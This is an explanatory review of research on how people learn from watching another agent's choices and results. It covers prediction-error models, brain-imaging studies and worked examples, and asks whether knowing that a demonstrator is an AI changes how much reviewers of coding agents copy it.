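# How people who oversee AI agents learn from watching them, and how knowing the agent is an AI changes what they learn

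## What an observer can learn from another agent's actions and results

Observational learning is learning by watching what another agent does and what results. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied it mostly in people who watch other people, but it also happens when someone reviews the work of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little or no help. Researchers call the agent that acts the demonstrator and the person who watches the observer. An overseer is an observer who also has to judge or correct what the demonstrator does.

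Suppose a coding agent is working on a program that crashes whenever a customer record lacks a postcode. It can add a check at the line where the crash occurs, or change the code that loads the records so that none arrives incomplete. A reviewer reads the agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its steps, and sees that it changed the loading code and that the tests then passed. The agent's choice is some evidence that this fix is the better one, provided the agent tends to choose well. The passing tests are also evidence for the fix, and that evidence depends on how good the tests are, not on the agent's judgement. Learning from the agent's choice, regardless of the result, is called action-based learning, or copying, while learning from the result is called outcome-based learning.

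The reviewer may also be learning about both the task, such as what to do the next time a record arrives with a gap in it, and the agent, including how good it is and how far to rely on it. A person can learn about the task without coming to trust the agent, just as they may pick up a useful trick from a programmer they still would not trust alone with the database. Overseers need the knowledge about the agent more, but most of the experiments below paid participants for getting the task right.

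### Two prediction errors

Burke, Tobler and colleagues (2010), in *Neural mechanisms of observational learning*, put both kinds of learning into formulas. They scanned the brains of 21 adults in Cambridge who were playing a two-armed bandit, a game with two options that pay off at different, unknown rates. The options were two abstract patterns, one of which gave a good result 80% of the time and the other 20%. A good result meant winning ten points in some sessions and not losing ten in others. Before each participant's choice, another player chose between the same two patterns. Depending on the trial, the participant saw that player's choice and its result, only the choice, or neither.

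Participants found the better pattern most often when they saw both the other player's choices and the results, less often when they saw only the choices, and least often when they relied on their own trial and error. They also copied more selectively when they could see results, picking the same pattern as the other player on 41.1% of trials, compared with 66.4% when they saw only the choices.

Burke and colleagues explain this with prediction errors. A prediction error is the difference between what the observer expected and what the observer then saw. For results, the rule is:

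Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the observer's estimate of what an option is worth, r is the result the demonstrator got from it, and the arrow means the new estimate replaces the old one. The term in brackets is the outcome prediction error. The learning rate, α, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far one error moves the estimate. A rate of 0 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a rate of 1 discards everything before the latest result (Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger, 2017, *Developmental Changes in Learning*). Psychologists had long used this rule for learning from one's own results. Burke and colleagues applied it to another person's results, with a separate learning rate, and then used the participant's own result to update the same estimate again.

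The matching rule for actions is:

A ← A + κ(1 − A)

A is the probability that the observer will choose an option. In Burke and colleagues' model, it is also the probability the observer assigns to the demonstrator choosing that option. The 1 indicates that the demonstrator did choose it, so the bracket is the action prediction error, which is small if the observer expected the choice and large if not. The action learning rate, κ, which Burke and colleagues call an imitation factor, has the same role as α. The probability that the observer will choose the other option falls to 1 − A.

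The action rule does not include the outcome, r, so it moves the observer toward whatever the demonstrator chose, and even a disastrous result immediately afterward does not reverse that shift. Unlike an outcome prediction error, the action error for a chosen option cannot be negative. Burke and colleagues reason that a choice does not contain a reward or punishment the way a result does, so an observer can at best pay more attention to unexpected choices.

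The scans gave some support to treating these as separate quantities. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, toward the side of the front of the brain, varied with the action error, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down near the midline, varied with the observed outcome error. Both findings come from a small sample and rest on statistical corrections confined to selected parts of the brain. Oddly, the ventral striatum, which responds to one's own unexpected rewards, became more active when the other player did worse than expected. That might reflect rivalry, but Burke and colleagues advise caution because their experiment had no non-social trials for comparison.

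The "other player" was a computer. A confederate sat with each participant in the waiting area, filled in the same forms and went to another room, after which a program made all the choices. The experiment therefore shows that people use both the actions and the results of a supposed human. Because no participants saw the same choices knowing that a program had made them, it cannot show whether that knowledge would have lowered κ.

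### One trial in numbers

This example uses the coding agent and invented numbers. The reviewer has no opinion about the loading fix at first, so the action tendency A and the value Q both start at 0.5. The outcome learning rate is 0.2. The action learning rate is 0.3 if the reviewer believes a human programmer made the choice, and 0.1 if they believe an AI made it. The demonstrator picks the loading fix and the tests pass, which counts as a result of 1.

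| | Believed human | Believed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Action learning rate, κ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Action tendency after the choice | 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65 | 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55 |
| Outcome learning rate, α | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value after the result | 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.60 | 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.60 |

The columns differ only in the identity label, which is what the reviewer has been told about who was acting. The lower κ for the AI is a hypothesis that people apply an action discount, meaning that they give less weight to a demonstrator's actions because they believe it is not human. Testing this requires experiments that change only the label.

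Giving the AI's choice less weight can be reasonable. If the tests had failed, r would have been 0 and the value would have dropped to 0.40 in both columns, but the action tendencies would still have risen to 0.65 and 0.55. The reviewer who discounted the AI's choice would have moved less toward a bad fix.

The example also makes two assumptions that the research does not settle. First, it applies both rules on the same trial, whereas Burke and colleagues used the action rule only where results were hidden, and the outcome rule where they were visible. Second, it keeps the two estimates separate. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (2020) proposes that an observed choice works like a small reward, which would directly affect the option's value. The two values in the bottom row would then no longer agree, and an experimenter who found a lower value for an AI's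 option could not tell from that alone whether people had discounted the AI's actions or its results.

Most overseers can also draw on their own experience of similar work. Burke and colleagues used separate learning rates for one's own results and someone else's, which allows an observer to rely more on one than the other. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* raises the possibility of an egocentric bias, with a lower learning rate for other people's choices than for one's own results. Its experiments showed the demonstrator's choices only in abstract form, without the movements that produced them, and it suggests that the gap might close if observers could watch the actions themselves. Reading an agent's log is probably closer to seeing choices in abstract form than to watching the actions.

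### Working out what the demonstrator wants

In emulation, an observer infers the demonstrator's goal from its actions and pursues that goal by other means. This helps when the actions themselves can't be copied. For example, a reviewer who understands that an agent changed a program's loading step to keep incomplete records out of the system can find another way to do that when the next program has no loading step.

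A related idea from computer science is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions bring rewards, while the inverse problem is to infer from an agent's actions the rewards that would explain them. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, asked whether people do something similar. Each of their 43 participants watched two agents choose between slot machines that dispensed three foods, each machine with its own hidden mix. Participants never saw which food came out, but they had studied the agents' tastes beforehand. One agent's tastes resembled the participant's own and the other's did not. Occasionally, participants chose a machine for themselves, knowing they might have to eat what it delivered.

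Copying the agent with similar tastes works well enough, but copying the agent with different tastes leads observers to the food they like least. Participants nevertheless chose their own best machine about equally often in both conditions. After watching the agent with different tastes, though, they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often. A person who simply reversed the agent's choices should also have chosen the best machine less often.

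Collette and colleagues then compared models of how participants had made these choices. Their copying model used the same action update as above, starting from 0.5, with an extra parameter that let it reverse what it had learned when the agent's tastes were opposite to the participant's. Each time the agent chose a machine, the inverse model raised the estimated chance that this machine delivered foods the agent liked, and lowered that chance for the machine the agent had passed over. It then used the participant's own tastes to determine the choice. The inverse model fitted better in both conditions and for almost every participant.

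The winning model only approximates inverse reinforcement learning, because the full calculation, over every sequence of foods the agent might have received, required too much computation. The models also differed most over the middle machine, and Collette and colleagues explain that the inverse model's parameters could account for individual differences in how much people liked the middle food. The copying model could only copy the agent's preferences or reverse them. Part of the inverse model's advantage may therefore come from describing people's tastes more flexibly, not only from describing how they learned. The pattern of choices between the best and worst machines also counts against plain copying, and it does not depend on how well the models fit.

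These agents, too, were simulated. Participants watched what they thought was a live video feed of "Franky" or "Andrew", and in the debriefing they all said they had believed the agents were real. They had also had a whole session to learn what each agent liked. Someone reviewing an AI agent may have little idea what it is trying to achieve beyond its instructions, which would make its choices much harder to interpret.

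People switch between these strategies. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty ran two brain-imaging studies with 30 participants each, described in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (2019) and published in *Neuron* as *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020). Participants watched an agent choose among slot machines that paid out green, red or blue tokens. Only one colour was valuable at a time, and it changed without notice. Only the agent knew which colour this was. Participants could see each machine's mix of colours, and on a third of the trials they played for themselves.

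On every trial one machine was out of order, which makes it possible to tell the strategies apart. If the agent keeps choosing the left machine, which has the most blue, and that machine then becomes unavailable, someone who copies will take whichever remaining machine the agent chose more often recently. Someone who emulates will take the remaining machine with more blue, even if the agent has rarely chosen it.

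Participants used both copying and emulation. Both the agent's recent choices and the colour it seemed to be seeking helped to predict what participants chose next. In the first study, a model that shifted between the strategies according to how reliable they were predicted choices with 76.5% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for the simplest model based on emulation alone. The shift depended on how well the observer could infer the agent's goal. *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, a commentary by Gonzalez and Chang on the published paper, reports that people favoured emulation when the colour mixes made the agent's goal easy to read, and favoured copying slightly more when the valuable colour stayed the same for longer.

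Charpentier and colleagues registered their models and analyses before collecting data for the second study, a good safeguard in a field where analysts have many choices to make. The second study replicated the behavioural pattern but only some of the brain results. According to Gonzalez and Chang, the signal for the reliability of emulation reappeared, but the one for the reliability of copying did not. Gonzalez and Chang also question whether models built around such a specific game will apply to other settings.

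If the account does carry over, an observer who finds an AI's goals hard to read should rely less on emulation and more on copying. The AI's bare choices would then have more influence on the observer, which is the opposite of an action discount. None of these studies tested this. In the token game, the experimenters also told participants that the agent knew which colour paid, whereas a reviewer has to find out whether an agent is competent.

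### Learning how far to follow the demonstrator

Kang, Moisa and colleagues (2024), in *Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning*, come closer to the reviewer's problem because their participants had to judge how good a demonstrator's choices were. Thirty volunteers from two Zurich universities watched demonstrators play a two-armed bandit in which one option paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%. Good demonstrators had learned the game and chose the better option on at least 70% of trials, while bad ones chose at random. Participants saw either the choices alone or the choices with their results. They predicted each choice before it appeared and then chose for themselves, but didn't see what their own choices earned until the experiment was over.

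The design separates the two kinds of learning. Participants could learn only from actions when they watched the good demonstrator without seeing results, and only from results when they watched the bad demonstrator, whose choices carried no information. Each participant completed two sessions. Before one, the experimenters used magnetic pulses to dampen activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the top of the midline at the front of the brain. Before the other, they stimulated the crown of the head as a control.

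Dampening the region made participants worse at learning from the good demonstrator's actions when they saw no results. It had no detectable effect on learning from the bad demonstrator's results or from participants' own. When participants could see the good demonstrator's results as well as actions, the impairment was no longer statistically detectable. Kang and colleagues suggest that the results may have made up for the weaker learning from actions, though they did not show this directly. There was no significant three-way interaction between stimulation, type of information and quality of demonstrator, so the claim that the effect is specific to actions rests on separate comparisons. The evidence that stimulation also hurt participants' predictions of the good demonstrator was weak. The conventional test gave p = 0.018, but the Bayes factor of 0.78 very slightly favored no effect.

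Kang and colleagues explain the impairment with a two-level learning model. Over several trials, the observer learns how predictable the demonstrator is, and that estimate determines how strongly each new action prediction error counts. κ therefore varies with what the observer has learned about this demonstrator so far. The model fitted participants' choices better than versions in which the stimulation acted directly on learning from actions or results. It also connects the two things a reviewer learns about, the agent and the task, because what the observer learns about the agent controls how much they then learn about the task from the agent's choices.

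A label identifying a demonstrator as a human or an AI could set the observer's starting estimate of how predictable the demonstrator is, and so the starting value of κ, which experience would then correct. This conjecture can't be tested with Kang and colleagues' data, because they told participants that all the demonstrators were people from an earlier study.

Predictability is only a proxy for quality. It worked in this experiment because the bad demonstrator acted at random, which made it both unpredictable and useless. But an agent can be predictable and still bad, like a coding agent that adds the same superficial check wherever a crash occurs. An observer who raised κ because this agent was predictable would learn its bad habit faster, and might see little evidence against the habit if results arrive slowly or the tests are poor.

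## The view that people give less weight to a machine's actions

A reviewer might learn less from a coding agent's choices than from a colleague's, even if both had equally good records, simply because the agent isn't a person. The case for expecting this action discount draws on research into imitation and into how people read other minds. It has four steps:

1. People copy a demonstrator partly because they see it as an agent like themselves, with intentions and a similar body or mind.
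2. They see machines this way less readily than they see other people.
3. The same action therefore influences them less when they believe a machine performed it.
4. Results don't depend on any of this, so the reviewer should learn just as much from them whoever acted.

The "like-me" hypothesis in psychology links social understanding to resemblance. *The shaping of social perception by stimulus and knowledge cues* (Cross, Ramsey and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the idea that people represent their own actions and other people's in a common code, and are especially sensitive to others who resemble them in body or mind.

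The likeness of minds involves what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means interpreting what something does by assuming that it has intentions and acts on them. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks of a virtual assistant as "intending" to optimise their schedule, which is easier than working through its code. A reviewer takes the same stance when they read the new loading code as an attempt to keep incomplete records out of the system. If they see the code as only a program's output, they have less reason to treat the change as a considered choice. Hechler and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people attributed mental states most readily to humans, less readily to robots and least readily to computers.

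People may also copy humans more than machines because they want to get along with other people. *Automatic imitation is modulated by stimulus clarity but not by animacy* (Wilt, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Lakin and Chartrand in which people told to get along with a stranger copied the stranger's face-touching more than people without that instruction did. A reviewer has no obvious reason to try to get along with a coding agent.

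### Involuntary imitation of humans and robots

Most of the evidence for a human advantage comes from automatic imitation, people's involuntary tendency to match movements they see. Heyes (2011), in *Automatic Imitation*, describes it as an effect in which movements irrelevant to the task make similar responses easier and dissimilar ones harder. *Little evidence for cultural differences in automatic imitation* describes the usual test. A participant lifts the index finger when a "1" appears on a screen and the middle finger when a "2" appears, and a hand on the same screen lifts either the same finger or the other one. People respond more slowly when the hand lifts the other finger, and the delay measures how strongly they imitate.

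The effect is well established. Wilt and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 161 studies that found an average effect of 0.95 standard deviations, with a stronger effect for human than for non-human agents. In an experiment by Press and others with opening and closing hands, the delay was 33 ms for a human hand and 6 ms for a robotic one. *Validation of an online imitation-inhibition task* found a smaller difference among 104 participants, 45 ms against 34 ms.

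Whole-arm movements gave similar results. *Atypical interference effect of action observation in autism spectrum conditions* used virtual characters so that the human and the robot could make exactly the same movements. Watching a conflicting movement disturbed non-autistic participants' arm movements only when the character looked human. Autistic participants showed no such effect.

But many of the experiments compared a realistic human movement with something much cruder. One that Wilt and colleagues review compared a human hand with moving squares, and only the hand had an effect. When Jansson and others compared a drawn finger with a drawn pen, or a hand with pairs of dots that moved in the same way, the human versions no longer had a stronger effect. A humanoid robot whose arm sped up and slowed down like a human's also interfered with people's movements about as much as a human did.

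How a demonstrator moves may matter more than whether it is human. *Automatic versus Voluntary Motor Imitation* found that people were no better at imitating a human demonstrator than at imitating a dot that moved according to the same biological laws. *Moving Just Like You* (Kupferberg, Huber and colleagues, 2012) concludes that interference depends on whether the agent and the observer can move in similar ways.

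Wilt and colleagues tested the quality of the images directly. They showed 65 young British adults videos of a human hand and a computer-generated one, told them which was which, and blurred some of the videos. The delay averaged 13 ms. Blurring cut it from 19 ms to 6 ms, but the type of hand made no detectable difference. Because the average delay was so small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest human advantage, though not one as large as in the early studies.

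Familiarity also seems to matter. *Automatic imitation of human and computer-generated vocal stimuli* reports that when Press and others repeated their test on a second day, the delay fell to 24 ms for the human hand and rose to 11 ms for the robotic one, which halved the gap. In *Sensorimotor experience enhances automatic imitation of robotic action*, Press, Gillmeister and Heyes (2007) attribute an increase in imitation of robots to such experience. If part of the human advantage comes from practice with human movements, that part is weak evidence of how people regard machines.

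### When only the belief changes

The text of a trajectory looks the same whether a person or a program produced it, so readers rely on the label to tell them which it was. Evidence about robotic hands therefore supports the argument only if believing that a machine is acting, and not just seeing a robotic hand, reduces imitation.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Liepelt and Brass, who in 2010 showed people a gloved hand and told them it was either human or wooden. People imitated it more when they believed it was human. Both later joined a larger replication, whose design Cracco, Liepelt and colleagues (2021) registered in advance. *Top-Down Modulation of Motor Priming by Belief About Animacy* (2023) reported that the belief had no effect in a sample of 199 people. Participants who saw the hand as more similar to themselves did imitate it more. This correlation fits the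 like-me hypothesis but doesn't show that the sense of similarity caused the imitation.

Press, Gillmeister and Heyes reached a similar conclusion earlier in *Bottom-up, not top-down, modulation of imitation by human and robotic models*. In one experiment, they gave a human hand a metal wire wrist and told participants it was robotic. The delay was 26 ms for this hand and 16 ms for the ordinary one. The difference was not reliable, and it was in the opposite direction to the action discount.

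Other experiments did find an effect of belief. In *The Control of Automatic Imitation Based on Bottom–Up and Top–Down Cues*, Klapper, Ramsey and colleagues varied both the agent's appearance and what people believed about it. Munoz reports for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that imitation dropped only when the agent neither looked human nor had a human label. If the same applied to learning from choices, people might discount an AI agent's choices little or not at all when it writes fluent, human-sounding explanations, even if they know it is an AI.

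Cross and colleagues describe further positive results. Moving dots interfered more with people's movements when they believed the dots came from a recording of a real person. In another experiment, people working alongside a humanoid robot were more likely to represent its actions in their own minds if they believed it ran on a biologically inspired neural network rather than an ordinary computer program. Both descriptions were of a machine, so the belief that matters most may be about how the agent works, not just whether it is human.

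To make their labels believable, Cross and colleagues showed participants in Leipzig a ten-minute fake documentary about two animation techniques, one based on recordings of human movement and the other on computer calculation. In the scanner, participants then watched videos of human and robot characters performing everyday actions. Labels attributed each set of videos to one technique or the other, but a computer had animated all of them. The 23 participants who believed the story rated the videos as smoother and more enjoyable when the movement was labelled as human. The character's appearance did not affect these ratings.

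The evidence from the brain data was much weaker. Regions involved in perceiving people and in thinking about their minds responded slightly more to the "human" movement, but these differences were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A programming error also made it impossible to separate the ratings of smoothness from those of enjoyment. The label affected what people said about the videos, but the study did not measure whether they would copy or learn from what they saw.

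These experiments give little reason to expect that a label alone will reliably change automatic imitation, but they don't rule it out. Wilt and colleagues think there are too few belief studies for a firm conclusion.

### Reading intentions into a gaze

Gaze-following is a more direct test of whether people see less intention in a machine. Earlier studies found that people followed a virtual agent's gaze more when they believed a human controlled it. Hechler and colleagues asked whether the same would hold for an AI.

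Their participants watched a virtual woman look at blocks on a table and decided whether she was asking for one or just inspecting them. Sometimes she made eye contact, and sometimes she looked at the same block twice. In one half of the experiment, participants were told that her eye movements came from recordings of real people, and in the other half that an AI had generated them. Her behaviour was equivalent in both halves. The final analysis included 125 people, recruited online in English-speaking countries, who each completed 192 trials.

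Participants gave her a block on 87% of trials with eye contact and 51% without it. Labelling her as a human or an AI had no overall effect. The label did interact significantly with the two gaze cues (p = 0.003), and Hechler and colleagues conclude that people saw more communicative intent in the supposed human when the cues were ambiguous. But the differences were tiny. When she looked twice at a block without making eye contact, people gave her one on 61.4% of trials under the human label and 59.9% under the AI label. When she made eye contact but looked at two different blocks, the figures were 77.3% and 76.6%. Neither difference was significant on its own, and the interaction was no longer significant when the researchers analysed each half of the experiment separately, though each analysis used less data.

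The label did lead participants to expect, before they started, that the AI version would communicate less well and be less enjoyable to interact with. Their ratings after each half no longer differed between the two versions. When asked at the end to compare the two directly, they preferred the "human" version's communication and found it more natural, even though both versions had behaved the same way.

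Hechler and colleagues suggest that people may take the intentional stance toward artificial agents by default, whatever they explicitly believe. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) similarly found that people who watched artificial agents learn by trial and error explained the agents' behaviour in terms of goals, knowledge and decisions. People may still attribute fewer intentions to a machine than to a person doing the same thing, but the evidence for this second step of the argument is weaker than it first appears.

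### From matching movements to learning from choices

Even a strong effect on automatic imitation would not show that people give less weight to a machine's actions when learning from them. In the finger task, the participant already knows which finger to lift and the moving hand is a distraction, so a delay of 30 ms doesn't show that anyone has learned anything. A reviewer watching an agent choose between two fixes does not know which is better, and uses the agent's choice to help find out. The gaze task involves a deliberate judgement, but participants judged what the woman wanted, not which block was the best choice.

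These findings apply to the action learning rate only if the likeness that strengthens involuntary matching, or makes a glance look like a request, also determines how strongly people treat a choice as evidence about which option is better.

One defence of this premise is that people learn from actions using some of the same mental processes they use to understand other people. When Kang and colleagues dampened activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, people learned less from actions. Cross and colleagues list the medial prefrontal cortex among the areas people use to think about other minds. But Kang and colleagues explain their result in terms of predictability, and a machine can be at least as predictable as a person.

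A more persuasive defence of this view is that a choice is evidence of an option's quality only if something connects the two. People don't conclude that heads is the better bet because a coin landed that way. When a person chooses, the connection is usually that they were trying to choose well. If a reviewer thinks of an AI as a program that isn't trying to do anything, its choices might seem more like coin flips.

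However, a machine's reliability can give people reason to learn from its actions even if they don't think it has intentions. Someone can copy a chess program's move without thinking that the program wants to win, because its moves usually lead to wins.

Emulation raises a different difficulty for the action discount. If people respond to an AI as they did to the agent in Charpentier and colleagues' token game, those who can't infer its goals will copy it more. Defenders of the discount have to explain why seeing no intentions in an AI would weaken copying as well as emulation.

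### What the view predicts

If people give less weight to a machine's actions, observers who believe they are watching an AI should have a lower action learning rate than observers who see the same choices and results but believe they are watching a person. The two groups should have the same outcome learning rate. General distrust of the AI, or inattention to it, would lower both rates.

The difference between learning from a human and learning from a machine should be clearest when observers see a good demonstrator's choices but not the results. If the demonstrator chooses at random and observers learn from the results, labeling it a human or a machine should make no difference.

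Timing also matters. In the earlier example, the invented action learning rates were 0.3 for a supposed human and 0.1 for a supposed AI. If the demonstrator picks the same fix every time and the observer sees no results, the observer's tendency to choose that fix after n choices is:

A = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − κ)ⁿ

The gap between the two labels is 10 percentage points after one choice, 21 after five and 6 after twenty. A lower learning rate mostly delays learning from a consistent demonstrator, so an experiment that measures only final choices could miss that people give substantially less weight to a machine's actions.

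Researchers therefore need to estimate both rates from the whole sequence of choices. *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* describes a suitable kind of model, with a separate rule for each kind of learning. Finding no difference in the outcome learning rate shows that it is unchanged only if the study is large enough to rule out a meaningful difference.

The prediction applies only where the result depends on the option and not on who chose it. Tests of a code change usually meet this condition. Lifting a heavy beam does not, because a robot's success is weak evidence of whether a person could do the same, so people might sensibly learn less from the machine's results as well.

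A lower action learning rate for an AI than for a human would not by itself show that people discount the AI's actions because it is unlike them, since they may also believe it is worse at the task. If the argument from likeness is right, observers should still give less weight to the AI's actions when they believe it is as good as the human, and the difference should be larger for observers who see the AI as less like themselves.

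## The view that identity is only a clue to competence, and the view that it hardly matters

On the competence account, people copy whoever they believe is good at the task. The word "AI" is one clue to ability, like a job title or years of experience, so it can raise copying or lower it. A reviewer who follows a coding agent less readily than a colleague may do so only because they think the agent is the worse programmer. In that case, they would give just as little weight to a weak colleague, and they would follow the agent more readily than the colleague if they thought it was better at the job.

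A second position is that the label hardly matters. People learn from other people all their lives, and they may apply the same habits to anything that behaves socially, without considering what it is. Both positions reject the action discount, but they differ on labels that carry a reputation. If observers think AIs are especially good at a task, then on the competence account they should copy a demonstrator more when they believe it is an AI, while on the second view the label should still make little difference.

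### From a belief about ability to a rate of copying

Suppose a bug has two possible fixes, and the reviewer has no idea which is better. They believe that the demonstrator picks the better fix with probability p. Once the demonstrator has chosen, the chance that its fix is the better one is also p. The action rule from earlier starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.5 + κ(1 − 0.5), which equals p when

κ = 2p − 1

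The action learning rate should therefore be 0.6 for a demonstrator that is right 8 times in 10, 0.2 for one that is right 6 times in 10, and 0 for one that chooses at random. If the demonstrator is wrong more often than right, κ is negative, and the reviewer should lean toward whichever fix it rejected. The formula is exact only for a first choice, before the reviewer knows anything else. Its only input about the demonstrator is how often it is right, so it makes no distinction between a person and an AI.

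The label affects the starting value of p. In this invented example, a reviewer expects a human programmer to be right 6 times in 10 and an AI to be right 8 times in 10, and holds each belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten choices. The reviewer then watches each demonstrator make 20 choices and get 12 right, and adds those 20 choices to the ten imagined ones.

| | Believed human | Believed AI |
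|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy at the start | 6/10 = 0.60 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Action learning rate this justifies | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Observed record | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Estimated accuracy afterwards | (6 + 12)/(10 + 20) = 0.60 | (8 + 12)/(10 + 20) = 0.67 |
| Action learning rate this justifies | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The gap in estimated accuracy falls from 0.20 to 0.07. After n observed choices with equal records, it is 0.20 × 10/(10 + n), so it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. It shrinks more slowly the more firmly the reviewer held the initial belief. If that belief had carried the weight of 100 observed choices rather than 10, the same 20 choices would leave the estimates at 0.60 and 0.77.

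If the starting beliefs are swapped, so that the reviewer expects the human to be better, the same calculation gives a lower action learning rate for the AI, which could easily be mistaken for an action discount.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer can tell which choices were right. When results are late or hidden, the reviewer has to rely on reputation and indirect signs of skill.

### When only the description of ability changes

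*Effects of described demonstrator ability on brain and behavior when learning from others* (Selbing, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a demonstrator's reputation when it didn't reflect real ability. The 38 participants, mostly university students in Stockholm, lay in a brain scanner and chose repeatedly between two abstract pictures. The aim was to avoid uncomfortable electric shocks to the wrist, which one picture was more likely to bring than the other. Before each choice, participants saw a demonstrator choose between the same pictures and saw whether a shock followed.

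The experimenters told participants that the demonstrators were earlier participants from either a group that had learned the task well ("Best") or a group that had learned it badly ("Worst"). In fact, a program made all the demonstrators' choices at random, so copying them was useless in both conditions, though participants could still learn from the results.

At least some participants copied anyway, as they were more likely to pick the same picture as a "Best" demonstrator than the same picture as a "Worst" one. This did not help them avoid shocks, because copying random choices leads to the worse picture as often as to the better one. The difference in copying did not detectably fade over the experiment. Each block of eight trials had a supposedly new demonstrator, so participants never saw a long record for any one person. But over the whole session they could have noticed that the "Best"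 group did no better, and they still rated it as better afterwards.

Testing these views requires separate rates for copying and for learning from the demonstrator's results, and Selbing and colleagues fitted both. Nineteen participants seemed to copy and to learn from results. Their copying rate was 0.19 higher for demonstrators described as "Best" than for those described as "Worst", while the same outcome learning rate fitted both. Another 17 seemed to learn only from results, and their outcome learning rates did not differ systematically with the description. The model that fitted best across all participants included a slightly negative copying rate for "Worst" demonstrators, so some people may have avoided whatever those demonstrators chose.

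The competence account predicts this pattern, including the avoidance, but the evidence for the pattern is thin. Selbing and colleagues had predicted that the description would change performance, and they looked at copying only after that prediction failed. The best overall model did only slightly better than the next two dozen. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people performed better after watching a demonstrator with a good reputation, apparently because they learned more from the demonstrator's results. Changes in pupil size suggested that people paid closer attention to a demonstrator they thought was competent.

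If a good reputation attracts attention, it could raise both learning rates. The brain scans did not support this explanation, since responses to the choices and results of "Best" and "Worst" demonstrators did not differ significantly. However, the eye-tracking data were too poor to examine participants' pupils again. Selbing and colleagues suggest that the stress of the scanner and a harder task may have made some participants more likely to copy. The two experiments do not establish which kind of learning a reputation affects, and both described the demonstrators as people.

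### Consistency as a sign of skill

An observer who has no description of a partner has to judge the partner's skill from behaviour. *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* studied which partner people choose to watch. Fifty-five people, recruited through the University of Melbourne's student portal, watched two partners each play 30 rounds of a game with three options, which paid off 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. They then picked one partner to watch for 60 more rounds, during which they also made their own choices but did not see what those choices earned.

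Both partners were simulations that learned at the same rate, though participants thought they were earlier human players. One nearly always chose the option it currently rated highest, while the other chose much more randomly. The researchers had expected people to prefer the more random partner, because it tries more of the options and the observer sees the results without having to try those options. In economic models of learning from others, the more random partner is also the better choice.

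Most participants preferred the consistent partner. In an exploratory analysis that also included pilot participants, the partner's past performance best predicted their choice. Its predictability mattered about half as much, and the information its choices provided had no reliable effect. Once people were watching, they also imitated a consistent partner more than a random one. This held among the 52 people who had picked each kind at least once, so the difference wasn't only due to habitual imitators preferring consistent partners. The consistent partner was also more successful in this design, so the effects of consistency and success are hard to separate.

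*Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) came closer to separating them, and its participants knew their adviser was an algorithm. The analysis covered 587 people in the UK, who chose 70 times per task among ten boxes with different average payoffs. After three tasks on their own, most participants received recommendations from one of three versions of the same algorithm. One version mostly stuck with the best box so far, one kept trying uncertain boxes, and one was in between. In simulations, the first two versions earned the same average reward, about 61 points.

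People's choices matched the sticking algorithm's advice an average of 57.2 times per task, compared with 35.0 times for the exploring one. Some of that gap could arise without anyone taking advice, since a player who has settled on a good box will often agree with an algorithm that has settled too. Bao and colleagues recognise this and also modelled the players' choices. They conclude that people are more willing to follow an algorithm that explores less than they do, possibly because they read its consistency as expertise.

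If that reading is right, participants were judging the machine's competence by an unreliable sign. This is still consistent with the competence account, which doesn't require people to judge ability well.

The experiment is also relevant to the argument from likeness. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm whose tendency to explore resembled their own. That result concerns similarity in style, though, not whether the adviser is a human or an AI. No group received the same advice from a supposed human, so the experiment can't show whether the word "algorithm" made participants less likely to follow the advice.

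### Choosing whom to watch

An expert who goes straight to the answer may be the best demonstrator to copy but still reveal less than a beginner who is trying out what the observer wants to know about. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, built a game around this idea. Players had to reach a treasure chest, often behind a coloured barrier, and only one of several wizards held the amulet that opened it. On each turn they could move, or stand still and watch a computer-controlled character take one step. They lost 3 points for moving, 5 for asking a wizard and 1 for watching.

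Ying and colleagues propose that people compare the cost of acting now with the expected cost of watching first:

Q = Σ pᵢ (c·Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

Each i is a guess about what the character wants and knows, and pᵢ is the probability the observer gives that guess. Tᵢ is the number of steps the observer would have to watch if the guess were true, c is the cost of watching one step, and Cᵢ is the cost of finishing the task with what the observer would then know. The observer should watch while Q is lower than the cost of acting now.

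Suppose that a player who acts now would lose 30 points, and that each step of watching loses one point. There is a 70% chance that the character is heading for the same kind of amulet, in which case four steps of watching would reveal the right wizard and the player would lose only 18 more points. Otherwise, the player would watch for six steps, learn nothing and still lose the full 30. The average loss from watching first is 0.7 × (4 + 18) + 0.3 × (6 + 30) = 26.2 points, so watching is better than acting now. If the chance were only 30%, the average loss would be 31.8 points, and acting now would be better.

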